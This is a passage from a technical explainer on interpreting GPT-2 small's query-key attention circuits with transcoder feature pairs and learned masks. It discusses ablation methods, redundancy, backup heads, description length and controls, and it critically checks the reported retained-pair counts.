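The activations appear in the sum, so a pair with a small entry and strong activations can have a steep slope. If two features never occur together in the right order, every product $a_i(t)\,c_j(s)$ is zero, and only the penalty acts on the multiplier, pushing it towards zero. Tokens that receive almost no attention in either pattern also contribute little, because $R$ and $P$ are both close to zero there. If a key feature has the same activation at every position, the terms for each attending token cancel, since both patterns sum to one.

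Rare pairs are still at a disadvantage, and the number of entries kept depends on a cut-off, which Wynroe and Sharkey don't report.

#### The missing bias term

In a footnote, Wynroe and Sharkey add that the score needs one more term, for the interaction between key features and the query transcoder's bias. A commenter asked what this term was for. It is the one bias term that survives the softmax, since the terms with the key bias cancel. It adds

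$$\sum_j c_j(s)\, \frac{\beta_Q^{(h)} \cdot v_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

to the reconstructed score. Without it, the mask would have to imitate a constant preference for certain keys by using pairs of features. It could do so only where suitable query features were active.

*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) derives the same split for a head's own biases and describes the bias term that doesn't cancel as attention based only on the content of the key. In GPT-2 small, the key transcoder's bias also cancels because the model doesn't use rotary embeddings.

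The bias term also matters for the retained count, because its values, one for each key feature in each head, can change the attention pattern without any feature pair. Wynroe and Sharkey don't specify whether the mask or the count includes these values.

### What the mask kept

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers numbered from zero. Each transcoder averaged 14 to 20 active features per token. At those averages, one attention score in one head has roughly 200 to 400 pair terms before masking.

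The mask removed more than 99.9 per cent of the 69 million entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000, depending on the layer. Because the feature map has a separate entry for each head, a pair that matters in three heads takes up three entries. Wynroe and Sharkey call the number of remaining entries large, although it is small compared with the original 69 million.

Most of the removed entries were easy to remove because most features were dead. The table gives the number of live features that Wynroe and Sharkey report for each layer. The last two columns are calculated from these numbers by multiplication.

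| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Possible live pairs | Live entries across 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 75,456 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 40,192 | 482,304 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 125,820 | 1,509,840 |

Only about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent of the original entries join two live features. The rest involve at least one dead feature, so masking them has no effect. Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge this in another footnote and say that the mask still removed 80 to 90 per cent of the entries between live features.

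The 80 to 90 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the retained count of 51,000, because removing that share of layer 10's live entries would leave about 150,000 to 300,000. The percentage might count each pair once however many heads use it, or the figures might come from different training runs. The post doesn't include an explanation, so the percentage is best treated as rough.

#### Few features, often active

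Wynroe and Sharkey were struck by how many features died, which they estimate at 80 to 95 per cent. The number of surviving features stayed about the same over many runs with different dictionary sizes and learning rates, which usually affect it considerably. They suggest that QK circuits may use surprisingly few of the features that the residual stream can hold, or that the transcoders may have trained poorly because they didn't use resampling, a technique that restarts dead features during training. The stability across runs gives the first explanation some support, but those runs didn't test the second because they all lacked resampling.

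Each layer also had more live key features than live query features, from about 1.6 times as many in layer 6 to 3.6 times as many in layer 2. Wynroe and Sharkey report this difference but don't explain it.

The surviving features fired often. If 14 to 20 of layer 6's 157 live query features are active on an average token, the average feature is active on about 9 to 13 per cent of tokens. For layer 10's key features, the range is about 3 to 4 per cent. Wynroe and Sharkey found that their features were, on average, active much more often than those of residual stream autoencoders at the same layers. They considered this worrying at first sight, because dictionary learning relies on each feature being active only occasionally. When many features are active together, they can interfere with one another.

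The number of active features can also overstate how many matter on a particular token. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a key dictionary for an induction head in a two-layer model, with an average of 92 active features. With all of them, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.88. Keeping only the strongest feature lowered this to 0.78, while removing only that feature lowered it to 0.008. This suggests that a few of the 200 to 400 pair terms in a GPT-2 score could account for most of its effect, although the example comes from a different model and a single prompt.

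### How closely the reconstruction followed the model

To test the reconstructions, Wynroe and Sharkey substituted them for a layer's true attention pattern while GPT-2 small ran. They measured the change in cross-entropy loss, a loss that is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement. The KL divergence used in training compares attention patterns instead.

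By both measures, the reconstruction recovered almost all the performance that the model lost when the pattern was removed. This is a forgiving baseline because, as the paper acknowledges, removing the pattern harms the model less than removing other components does.

They also compared attention patterns by eye, including those of head L6H0 on a random passage of web text. The patterns from the transcoders alone and from the masked feature map both looked highly accurate, with small discrepancies where the head spread its attention more widely, likely because the softmax is more sensitive there. When a token has weight $A$, a small change in its score changes the weight by $A(1-A)$ times as much. An error of 0.1 in the score shifts a weight of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a weight of 0.99 by only about 0.001. A mask could therefore look very accurate on heads that concentrate on one token and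 still omit terms that matter elsewhere.

Accurate reconstruction from few features is not always easy. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues struggled to match attention patterns with few active features when each query feature could interact with only one key feature.

### Feature pairs for attending to names

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the method on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They chose a behaviour that other researchers had already explained so that they couldn't pick an easy case themselves. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had traced GPT-2 small's performance of this task to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven groups.

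Two of those heads are in layer 10. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists L10H0 as a name mover, which attends to the right name and makes it more likely as the next word. It lists L10H7 as a negative name mover, which makes the names it attends to less likely. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 suppress tokens that the model is already predicting.

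In the masked feature map, the same feature pair was the most active for both layer 10 heads when they attended to names. The key feature fired on names, most strongly on the last token of names that span several tokens. Wynroe and Sharkey found the stronger firing on last tokens confusing and thought it might involve information from the previous token. The query feature, which looked uninterpretable at first, turned out on closer reading to fire where a name would make sense next, often after a verb or preposition in a passage about several people.

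One pair can serve two heads with opposite effects because the QK and OV circuits are separate. The pair helps explain why both heads attend to names, but what each head does with the name depends on its OV circuit, which the method doesn't decompose.

A second query feature interacted strongly with the same key feature. It fired on titles that a name should follow, which is a different reason for attending to names. The query features affected L10H0 to different degrees. From this, Wynroe and Sharkey speculate that "moving names" may be several tasks, with different heads specialising in different contexts, which could explain why GPT-2 small has several name movers that seem redundant. They didn't test the idea, for example by checking whether L10H0 matters more in some contexts than in others.

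The name pair also leaves out part of the known mechanism. A feature that fires on any name fires on both "Mary" and "John", so it can't explain why a head prefers "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* attributes that preference to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which detect the repeated name and steer the name movers' attention away from it. Their influence would have to appear in other query or key features, but Wynroe and Sharkey don't identify any.

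The sprint on single heads found the same gap in L9H9, another name mover. The strongest feature combination there paired a query feature for "names appeared earlier" with a key feature for first names, but this combination was also the strongest for both occurrences of "John". This independent result makes it more plausible that name movers rely on a general name pair. It also suggests that the largest pair may not explain why a head attends to one candidate over another.

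### Other pairs, and a feature for the start token

Wynroe and Sharkey also sampled features at random and looked at the pairs the mask had kept. They present two pairs from layer 10. In one, the query feature fires on months and the key feature on numbers. The token after "March", for instance, is often a day of the month, and a number earlier in the text might serve as a naive guess.

The other pair involves social media, and its query feature fires on prompts to sign up, follow or subscribe. The key feature fires in similar passages and seems to contain clues about the subject, such as whether the text is about videos or news. Those clues would help the model complete a phrase like "Subscribe to". This key feature contributed strongly to the scores of several heads.

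One of the densest query features was harder to interpret because the texts on which it fired most strongly had no obvious theme. In the masked feature map, one of its strongest partners was a key feature that fired only on the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text. This pair affected several heads. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore suggest that the query feature causes heads to attend to the start token. Many heads attend there by default when there is nothing useful to copy, which in effect turns them off. A head may need to do this often, which would explain why the feature is active on many tokens.

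The query bias could also produce attention to the start token, but that preference would be the same for every attending token, whereas a query feature can turn it on and off. The example therefore suggests that attention to the start token is at least partly a response to the text. It also shows a practical use for the feature map, since the query feature's own top examples were almost uninformative.

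These interpretations rest mainly on reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that this makes it easy to see a theme that isn't there, and think the risk is probably twice as great for relationships between two features. They don't report interventions on individual pairs, such as removing the month-to-number pair and checking whether the heads stop attending to numbers. Kamath and colleagues did intervene on features, and when they suppressed the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles in a set of heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

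Wynroe and Sharkey call their results preliminary. They tested a few layers of one model, didn't search all the training settings thoroughly, and don't know how the required dictionary sizes grow with the model. That growth could become a practical obstacle, because the method starts from the full feature map. They could usually find pairs that explained behaviour that was already understood, and most of the features they sampled at random seemed to make sense. The named pairs show that a learned mask can find meaningful interactions. But many features and pairs remained "extremely opaque", and they don't give a count of either group, so the share of the 25,000 to 51,000 retained entries that people can interpret is unknown.

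## How does ablation test whether the discarded pairs matter?

A mask that sets most multipliers to zero implies that the discarded feature pairs make little difference to where a head attends. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model's computation and measuring what changes.

To test a masked feature map, ablation first computes the attention pattern from only the query-bias term and the pairs above the cut-off. The KL divergence between the true pattern and this new one is the first measure of error. The model then runs on the same text with the new pattern in place of the true one. The layer's heads can still copy the same information, but they combine it in different proportions, and the later layers process the result.

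Two more measures, also used in the GPT-2 experiments, compare the model's outputs: the KL divergence between next-token predictions (the output KL) and the change in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can miss changes that the output KL detects. Suppose the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 in two places, and the new pattern changes these to 0.8 and 0.3125. The average cross-entropy stays at 0.69 nats because the improvement in one place offsets the decline in the other. But if each place has only one other possible token, the output KL averages about 0.15 nats.

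It helps to also run the test with the full feature map. Both runs contain the transcoders' reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes from the mask.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the values that researchers substitute for a removed part. Zero ablation uses zero, as a mask does for a discarded pair's contribution to the score. Mean ablation uses the average over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation uses the value from another text, often one altered so that the right answer changes.

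Most feature pairs are normally zero, because most features are inactive on most tokens. But if a pair's features are active almost everywhere, setting the pair to zero can produce scores that the model never normally computes. Some of the damage then comes from giving later layers unusual input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation of whole heads and MLPs was too aggressive, and that more of them had to be kept to maintain performance. The number of parts that seem necessary therefore depends partly on how they are ablated.

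Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference texts. If a pair always adds 2 to the score of the start token, replacing that amount with its average at that position changes nothing, so the pair appears not to matter. The average can also be a value that never occurs, such as 0.1 for a pair that adds 10 to the score in 1 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), mean ablation is a weaker test than substituting any value the ablated part takes in the training data, and early results suggested that the stricter test was much harder to pass.

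Resample ablation uses values that do occur, but they can carry misleading information. A contribution from a text about someone else might direct a head to the wrong name, which does more damage than removing the contribution. Resampling also preserves anything that the two texts share. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only position information, which is the same for every input, so resampling preserves it but zero ablation destroys it. Whether the connection belongs to the correct explanation therefore depends on the ablation.

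*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the ablated value with a constant trained to minimize average loss. Zero, mean and resample ablation can't give a lower average loss, so any extra loss they cause comes from the choice of replacement value.

### Why removing one pair at a time misleads

Suppose two feature pairs each add 3 to the score of one key, and the only other key scores 0. With both pairs, the first key scores 6 and receives 0.998 of the attention. If either pair is removed, it still receives 0.953, so each pair looks dispensable on its own. If both are removed, its share falls to 0.5. The pattern KL is about 0.04 nats after one removal and 0.68 after two, or 17 times as large.

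The contributions add up in the score, and the redundancy comes from the softmax, which is nearly flat when one key already has almost all the attention. This flatness also affects methods that estimate the effect of a removal from the gradient, without removing anything. At a weight of 0.998, the gradient predicts that removing both pairs would lower the weight by 0.015, but the real drop is 0.498. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that such estimates missed many important queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They corrected this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

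Pairs can also cancel each other out. If one pair adds 4 to the first key's score and another subtracts 4, the two keys receive equal attention. Removing both pairs changes nothing, but removing only one moves nearly all the attention to one key or the other.

| Contributions to the first key | Both pairs kept | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.5 |
| +4 and −4 | 0.5 | 0.018 without +4, 0.982 without −4 | 0.5 |

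Redundancy can also occur between tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Suppressing one token's score moves the attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. In this case the pattern KL is large but the output KL is zero, and both measurements are correct.

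### What a mask trained on joint removal can miss

The mask in GPT-2 small was trained on the error from making all its removals at once. This protects it from the worst mistake in the +3 example, dropping both pairs, because that would raise the error sharply. The mask could still drop one of them.

If the two pairs always occur together at the same strength, raising one pair's multiplier from one to two and dropping the other pair leaves the score unchanged. This reduces the L0.5 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, so training can lower the loss this way unless multipliers are capped at one. Small random differences in training may determine which pair is kept. The masked map would then show one contribution of 6 where the model has two contributions of 3.

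Pairs that cancel each other are even easier to lose, because dropping both lowers the penalty without changing the pattern. But if one of their query features later appears without the other, the head's attention shifts in a way the masked map doesn't predict. A zero multiplier means only that the rest of the mask can reproduce the training patterns without that pair, which may still have an effect in the model.

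One check is to switch off a single feature in the model and see whether the masked map predicts the resulting attention pattern. Another is to restore discarded pairs in random groups. Testing every combination isn't feasible, since even 25,000 retained entries form about 312 million combinations of two.

Exhaustive tests are possible on much smaller sets. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) fine-tuned models so that a behaviour depended on fewer connections between components, then removed the remaining connections two at a time. Across 48 runs and 169,476 ablations, every set contained connections whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. These connections were between heads and MLPs in altered models, so feature pairs may interact at a different rate. Still, assuming that feature pairs act independently would be risky.

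### Sufficiency and necessity

Retained pairs are sufficient if they reproduce the attention pattern on their own, and necessary if removing only them destroys it. In the first two-key example, the entry of 1.5 is close to sufficient, because keeping only that entry changes the pattern little, and necessary, because removing it reverses the pattern. In the +3 example, either pair is nearly sufficient, but neither is necessary.

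Wynroe and Sharkey tested whether the retained pairs are sufficient by substituting the masked pattern into GPT-2 small. They don't report the reverse test, which would remove the retained pairs and restore the discarded ones. If the attention pattern stayed largely intact under that test, the retained pairs would be one adequate explanation among several.

Testing only for sufficiency can be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that preserved accuracy well when all other heads were set to zero. But removing this set did much less harm than removing a competing set. The paper suggests that the other heads could do the same work, or that zeroing them had removed interference.

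A retained set can also be necessary as a whole when few of its connections are necessary individually. On the name task that Wang and colleagues studied, Senthil Kumar found that removing the whole retained set lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Removing retained connections one at a time lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 for typically only 2.5 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the task.

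A fair random control would draw from live feature pairs with sizes and frequencies similar to those of the retained pairs. Most entries in the GPT-2 map involve a dead feature, so removing a random sample of all entries would do almost nothing and make any retained set look important by comparison.

Even with a good control, showing that a set is necessary for a behaviour doesn't show that it is specific to that behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared sets of heads and MLPs across six tasks and five models. With one discovery method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The equivalent check for feature pairs would be to test whether removing the name pairs harms predictions of names more than predictions of other words.

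### When the baseline is too weak

Researchers often report how much of the damage from a complete ablation the reconstruction avoids:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{masked}}}{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{true}}}$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy when the attention pattern is fully ablated, masked, or left unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same form to score sets of neurons.

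If removing a layer's entire pattern barely raises the loss, the test is insensitive to that pattern, and a high recovered share is weak evidence that the discarded pairs don't matter. Suppose removing the pattern raises the average loss by 0.050 nats. Of this, 0.048 comes from removing common behaviour such as attending to the previous token, and 0.002 comes from removing a name lookup that matters for one token in a thousand, where its absence raises the loss by 2 nats. A mask that removes only the lookup still recovers 96 per cent, although it makes the model about seven times less likely to predict the right name when the lookup matters.

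A stronger baseline makes the score more informative. The baseline can give each head its average attention pattern, or it can keep only the query-bias term. Comparing against the second baseline shows how much the feature pairs add to a constant preference for certain keys.

Choosing a task that depends on the head also helps. For a name mover head, the loss on tokens where a name comes next is more informative than the loss on general web text. Reporting the error for each head reveals failures that an average could hide. If 11 heads have a pattern KL of 0.01 nats and the twelfth has 0.6, the average is only 0.06 nats.

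Averages over text can hide failures too. Miller and colleagues found that the set of heads Wang and colleagues identified as the circuit for the name task matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Some methods that split a model's weights go further and search for the ablations that do the most damage.

### How much the scores depend on the method

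A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it for the name task by how much the circuit favoured the right name over the wrong one, and found that the circuit's preference was 87 per cent of the full model's. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only at positions outside the circuit. The version they considered closest to the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 per cent.

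Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the result. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first puts the circuit at 89 per cent of the full model, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can predict that a name should come next, while mean ablation over similar prompts leaves that information in place and tests which name the circuit predicts. The choice matters for the name pair in GPT-2's layer 10, which fires on names in general. Its contribution would be similar across prompts with names in the same positions, so it might look unimportant under mean ablation but essential under zero ablation.

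Later work also found results that depend on the type of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

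### Compensation by later heads

The output measures have another weakness, because later parts of the model can compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across several model families and sizes when they ablated individual heads on general training text. The compensation was noisy and didn't fully restore the lost effect.

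Backup heads can hide most of the damage that ablation does on a particular task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name, measured in logits (the scores behind its next-token probabilities), fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

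Because later heads can compensate, a mask that drops an important name pair could leave the model's output almost unchanged. The pattern KL avoids this problem because it measures the error before any later head can respond. To measure the effect on the output without this compensation, researchers can hold later heads at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads this way after removing the main name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

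## How can one tell whether the number of retained pairs is reasonable?

The GPT-2 small mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries of a layer's feature map. Wynroe and Sharkey compare this number with the size of the full map and with the number of features in residual stream autoencoders. Other comparisons give quite different impressions, and no comparison of sizes can show that a mask has kept the right number of pairs. Showing that requires testing how the error changes with the count, the choice of pairs and the data.

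### Choosing a denominator

The mask kept 0.04 to 0.07 per cent of the full map's 69 million entries. This percentage depends heavily on the size of the dictionaries, which the experimenter chooses. If Wynroe and Sharkey had doubled both dictionaries and the same features had survived, the map would have had 276 million entries, and the retained share would have been a quarter as large with no change in the explanation.

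Counting only the entries that join two live features avoids this problem. The post gives one range for all three layers, so the table shows the share at each end of that range. The last column shows how many entries would remain if the mask removed 80 to 90 per cent of the live ones, as Wynroe and Sharkey state.

| Layer | Live entries | Share kept if 25,000 remain | Share kept if 51,000 remain | Remaining after removing 80–90% |
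|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 905,472 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 91,000–181,000 |
| 6 | 482,304 | 5.2% | 10.6% | 48,000–96,000 |
| 10 | 1,509,840 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 151,000–302,000 |

The stated percentage fits only layer 6, and only if that layer's count is near the top of the range. It could fit all three layers if each pair is counted once, even if it appears in several heads. Layer 10, for example, would then keep about 12,600 to 25,200 pairs, each appearing in one to four heads on average. The figures can't be fully reconciled without a count for each layer.

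Someone using the map would usually want to know which key features a given query feature makes a head attend to. Dividing the retained entries by the number of live query features and by 12 heads gives an average of about 8 to 30 key features, out of the 256 to 524 that are live. A list of that length is readable, although a few query features may have very long ones.

### Comparing pairs with features and weights

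Wynroe and Sharkey describe the number of retained pairs as well within an order of magnitude of the number of features in residual stream autoencoders for the same layers. Bloom lists 24,576 features each for layer 2 (*gpt2-small · 2-res-jb*) and layer 6 (*gpt2-small · 6-res-jb*). The mask kept between one and two times that many entries, which is consistent with Wynroe and Sharkey's description.

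But this compares pairs with features. The transcoders have only 413 to 736 live features per layer, counting queries and keys together, which is at most 3 per cent of Bloom's dictionary size. With Bloom's features on both sides, the feature map would have about 7.2 billion entries across 12 heads. The retained count therefore looks ordinary compared with the number of autoencoder features, but tiny compared with the number of pairs they could form.

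The relevant number for explaining a single attention score is how many pairs are active at once. Wynroe and Sharkey don't report how many of the 196 to 400 pair terms in a score remain after masking. If retained pairs were no more common than other live pairs, a score in layer 6 would keep about 10 to 42 terms. The real number is probably higher, because training tends to drop rare pairs first.

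One can also compare how many numbers the original weights and their replacement require. The query and key matrices of one GPT-2 small layer hold 2 × 768 × 768 = 1,179,648 weights. A masked map that replaces them still needs the encoder vectors that detect the live features. Layer 2 has 668 of these vectors, each of length 768, for a total of 513,024 numbers, and the retained entries add at most 51,000. Not counting biases and the positions of the entries, the replacement is a little under half the size of the original, and it only approximates the attention pattern. Most of its size comes from the encoder vectors, so halving the number of retained entries would shrink it by less than 5 per cent.

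However, storage is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. If a feature is interpretable, a person can replace its vector of 768 numbers with a label such as "months", but they still have to read through the list of pairs.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this kind of accounting into a criterion for choosing sparse autoencoders. The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to transmit it. Among explanations whose error stays within a set tolerance, their criterion selects the shortest. If $L_0$ features out of a dictionary of $D$ are active on a token, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most about

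$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The $\log_2 D$ bits identify a feature, and the $B$ bits give its activation. For an autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 65 active features out of 25,000, and 7 bits per activation, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers of the activation vector at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction is imperfect.

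Fewer active features don't always mean a shorter description. For example, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of this description at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. Both are longer than 1,405 bits.

A similar effect occurs when a dictionary splits features unnecessarily. Suppose two features are each active on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. Adding a third feature for tokens where both are active, and using the first two only when one is active without the other, lowers the average number of active features per token from 0.20 to 0.19. But the number of bits needed to specify which features are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. In a feature map, splitting can also increase the number of pairs. If a query feature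 with 30 key partners splits into three variants that all keep the same partners, 30 pairs become 90 without explaining anything new.

The same reasoning can price a mask. Stating which $k$ of $N$ entries it keeps takes approximately

$$N\left(-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right), \qquad p = \frac{k}{N}$$

bits. For 25,000 of layer 6's 482,304 live entries, $p$ is about 0.052, and the cost is about 0.29 bits per entry, or 142,000 bits in total. That is 5.7 bits per retained pair before storing any values. Values of 8 bits each would add 200,000 bits.

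Choosing the same 25,000 entries from the full map of 69 million would take about 12.9 bits per entry. Listing the live features first takes only about 2,000 bits in total, and each pair then takes 5.7 bits. By this measure, padding a map with dead features barely makes a mask look more impressive.

Total description length is nevertheless a weak test of the number of retained pairs. By the formula for activations, the active features in layer 6 take roughly 400 to 600 bits per token, or at least 400 million bits over a million tokens. A mask with 25,000 entries takes about 342,000 bits and is encoded only once, so doubling it would hardly change the total. Comparing masks that use the same transcoders and have the same error is more useful, because the activations then take the same number of bits.

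Description lengths are comparable only at equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that description length therefore can't select the number of active features for an autoencoder of a given width, because changing that number also changes the reconstruction. Likewise, description length can rank two masks with the same pattern KL, but it can't determine how much KL is acceptable.

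There is some evidence that shorter descriptions are also easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared versions with the same reconstruction error. In the version with the shortest description, the features resembled pen strokes. Denser versions had features that were small fragments, while sparser versions had features that looked like whole digits from the training data. This evidence comes from one simple dataset and relies on judging the features by eye.

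### Plotting error against count

A more direct approach is to train masks at many penalty strengths and plot the pattern KL against the number of entries kept. If the KL barely changes between 50,000 and 25,000 entries but rises steeply below that, 25,000 is a defensible count. If it rises smoothly as entries are removed, the count mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of penalty. Wynroe and Sharkey don't report such a curve, and they give one range of counts for three layers, so readers can't match a count to its error.

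If the number of retained pairs stayed about the same as the penalty changed, that would be further evidence that the number is reasonable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which an average of 11 features were active. One type of autoencoder had about 11 active features across a wide range of penalty strengths, so the data seemed to determine the number more than the penalty did.

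The number of nonzero entries can still overstate how many matter. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each query feature to interact with only one key feature, about 1,000 features made nearly all of the useful contribution in almost every variation, no matter how many features they added. When they trained on several heads at once, the remaining features tended to cancel out, with half raising attention scores and half lowering them. One can check for this by removing the weakest retained pairs in growing groups until the error rises.

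Researchers also use these curves to compare methods. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting a model's weights gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did. But a better trade-off doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right parts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with a larger version of their synthetic data, which has 50 known features and again 11 active on average. They trained an autoencoder limited to 5 active features and compared it with one they built by hand from the true features, with the same limit. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the hand-built one, so choosing by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. The trained autoencoder did better by mixing correlated features, so that each dictionary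 entry could partly represent features that the limit kept inactive.

A mask that is too small can similarly compensate for a dropped pair by strengthening another. The KL is then low for a mask of that size, even though the retained pairs don't match the model's own interactions.

### When too few features are active

The transcoders have their own sparsity setting, and any error in it affects the number of retained pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing even slightly too few active features can matter. In data with five features, of which two were active on average, an autoencoder allowed two active features learned all five exactly. When they started another autoencoder from that correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8, training moved it away. The learned features that tended to occur with a common feature mixed in part of it, and those that tended not to occur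 with it mixed in a negative part.

Having too many active features also caused mixing, but many dictionary entries stayed correct, whereas having too few affected every entry. Correcting the number later in training helped only if it had started too high. If it had started too low, the features already learned stayed partly wrong.

In real models nobody knows the correct number, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a proxy, the average absolute cosine between every two decoder vectors. It should be higher when many vectors contain pieces of the same features. On their synthetic data, it was lowest at the true setting. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it jumped when fewer than about 200 features were active, and autoencoders near that point were also best at detecting labelled concepts. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active features. The researchers caution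 that the proxy can have a broad, flat minimum, so it is better at ruling out settings that are clearly too low than at finding the best one.

The GPT-2 transcoders average 14 to 20 active features, which may be enough because they belong to a smaller model and only have to reproduce one layer's attention pattern. That may take far fewer features than reproducing the whole residual stream. Wynroe and Sharkey don't report how the retained pairs change with the number of active features. If that number is too low, a query feature could combine several concepts, and one retained pair could stand for several interactions. The proxy might also be harder to interpret here, since two query features that make heads attend to the same keys should have similar decoder vectors even if neither combines several concepts.

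### Comparing masks of the same size

A retained set should also do better than other sets of the same size. The simplest control is a random sample of live entries. A harder one keeps the largest entries of the feature map, and the hardest of the three ranks entries by their typical contribution, which also takes the activations into account. Wynroe and Sharkey don't report any of these controls. If ranking by contribution worked as well as the learned mask at every size, training the mask would add little.

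Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran controls of this kind on circuits made of connections between heads and MLPs. They tested four circuits that researchers had found in transformers and two from programs compiled into transformers. For each circuit, they drew 100 random circuits of a chosen size and tested whether the original matched the full model better than at least 90 per cent of them. Two were in GPT-2 small, one for the name task and one for completing a date range with a later year. Both of these circuits passed, even against random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections.

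The two GPT-2 circuits beat random circuits but could still have been the wrong size. To look for unnecessary connections, Shi and colleagues added a random path to a circuit, removed one of the new connections, and measured the change. They repeated this thousands of times to estimate the effect of removing a connection that presumably does nothing. Both circuits contained connections whose removal had no more effect than that. About half of the connections in the year circuit, and about 20 per cent in the name circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

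The same test would work for a feature map. One would add randomly chosen discarded live pairs to the mask, measure the effect of removing them, and look for retained pairs that matter no more than these do. Redundant pairs can each look dispensable when removed alone, so removing pairs cumulatively, as Shi and colleagues also did, is safer than adding up the effects of single removals.

The features also need a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed fixed at random values, or whose decoder stayed close to its random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72 for full training.

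The results are less damning for the version whose decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their initial values, because those vectors could still learn a good deal. The limit allows a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the initial one, which is far more alignment than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. For query-key pairs, the strictest control would train a mask on transcoders with fully frozen random directions. If that mask reached a similar KL with a similar number of entries, neither figure would be evidence that the trained features are meaningful.

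### Repeating the training on other data and dictionaries

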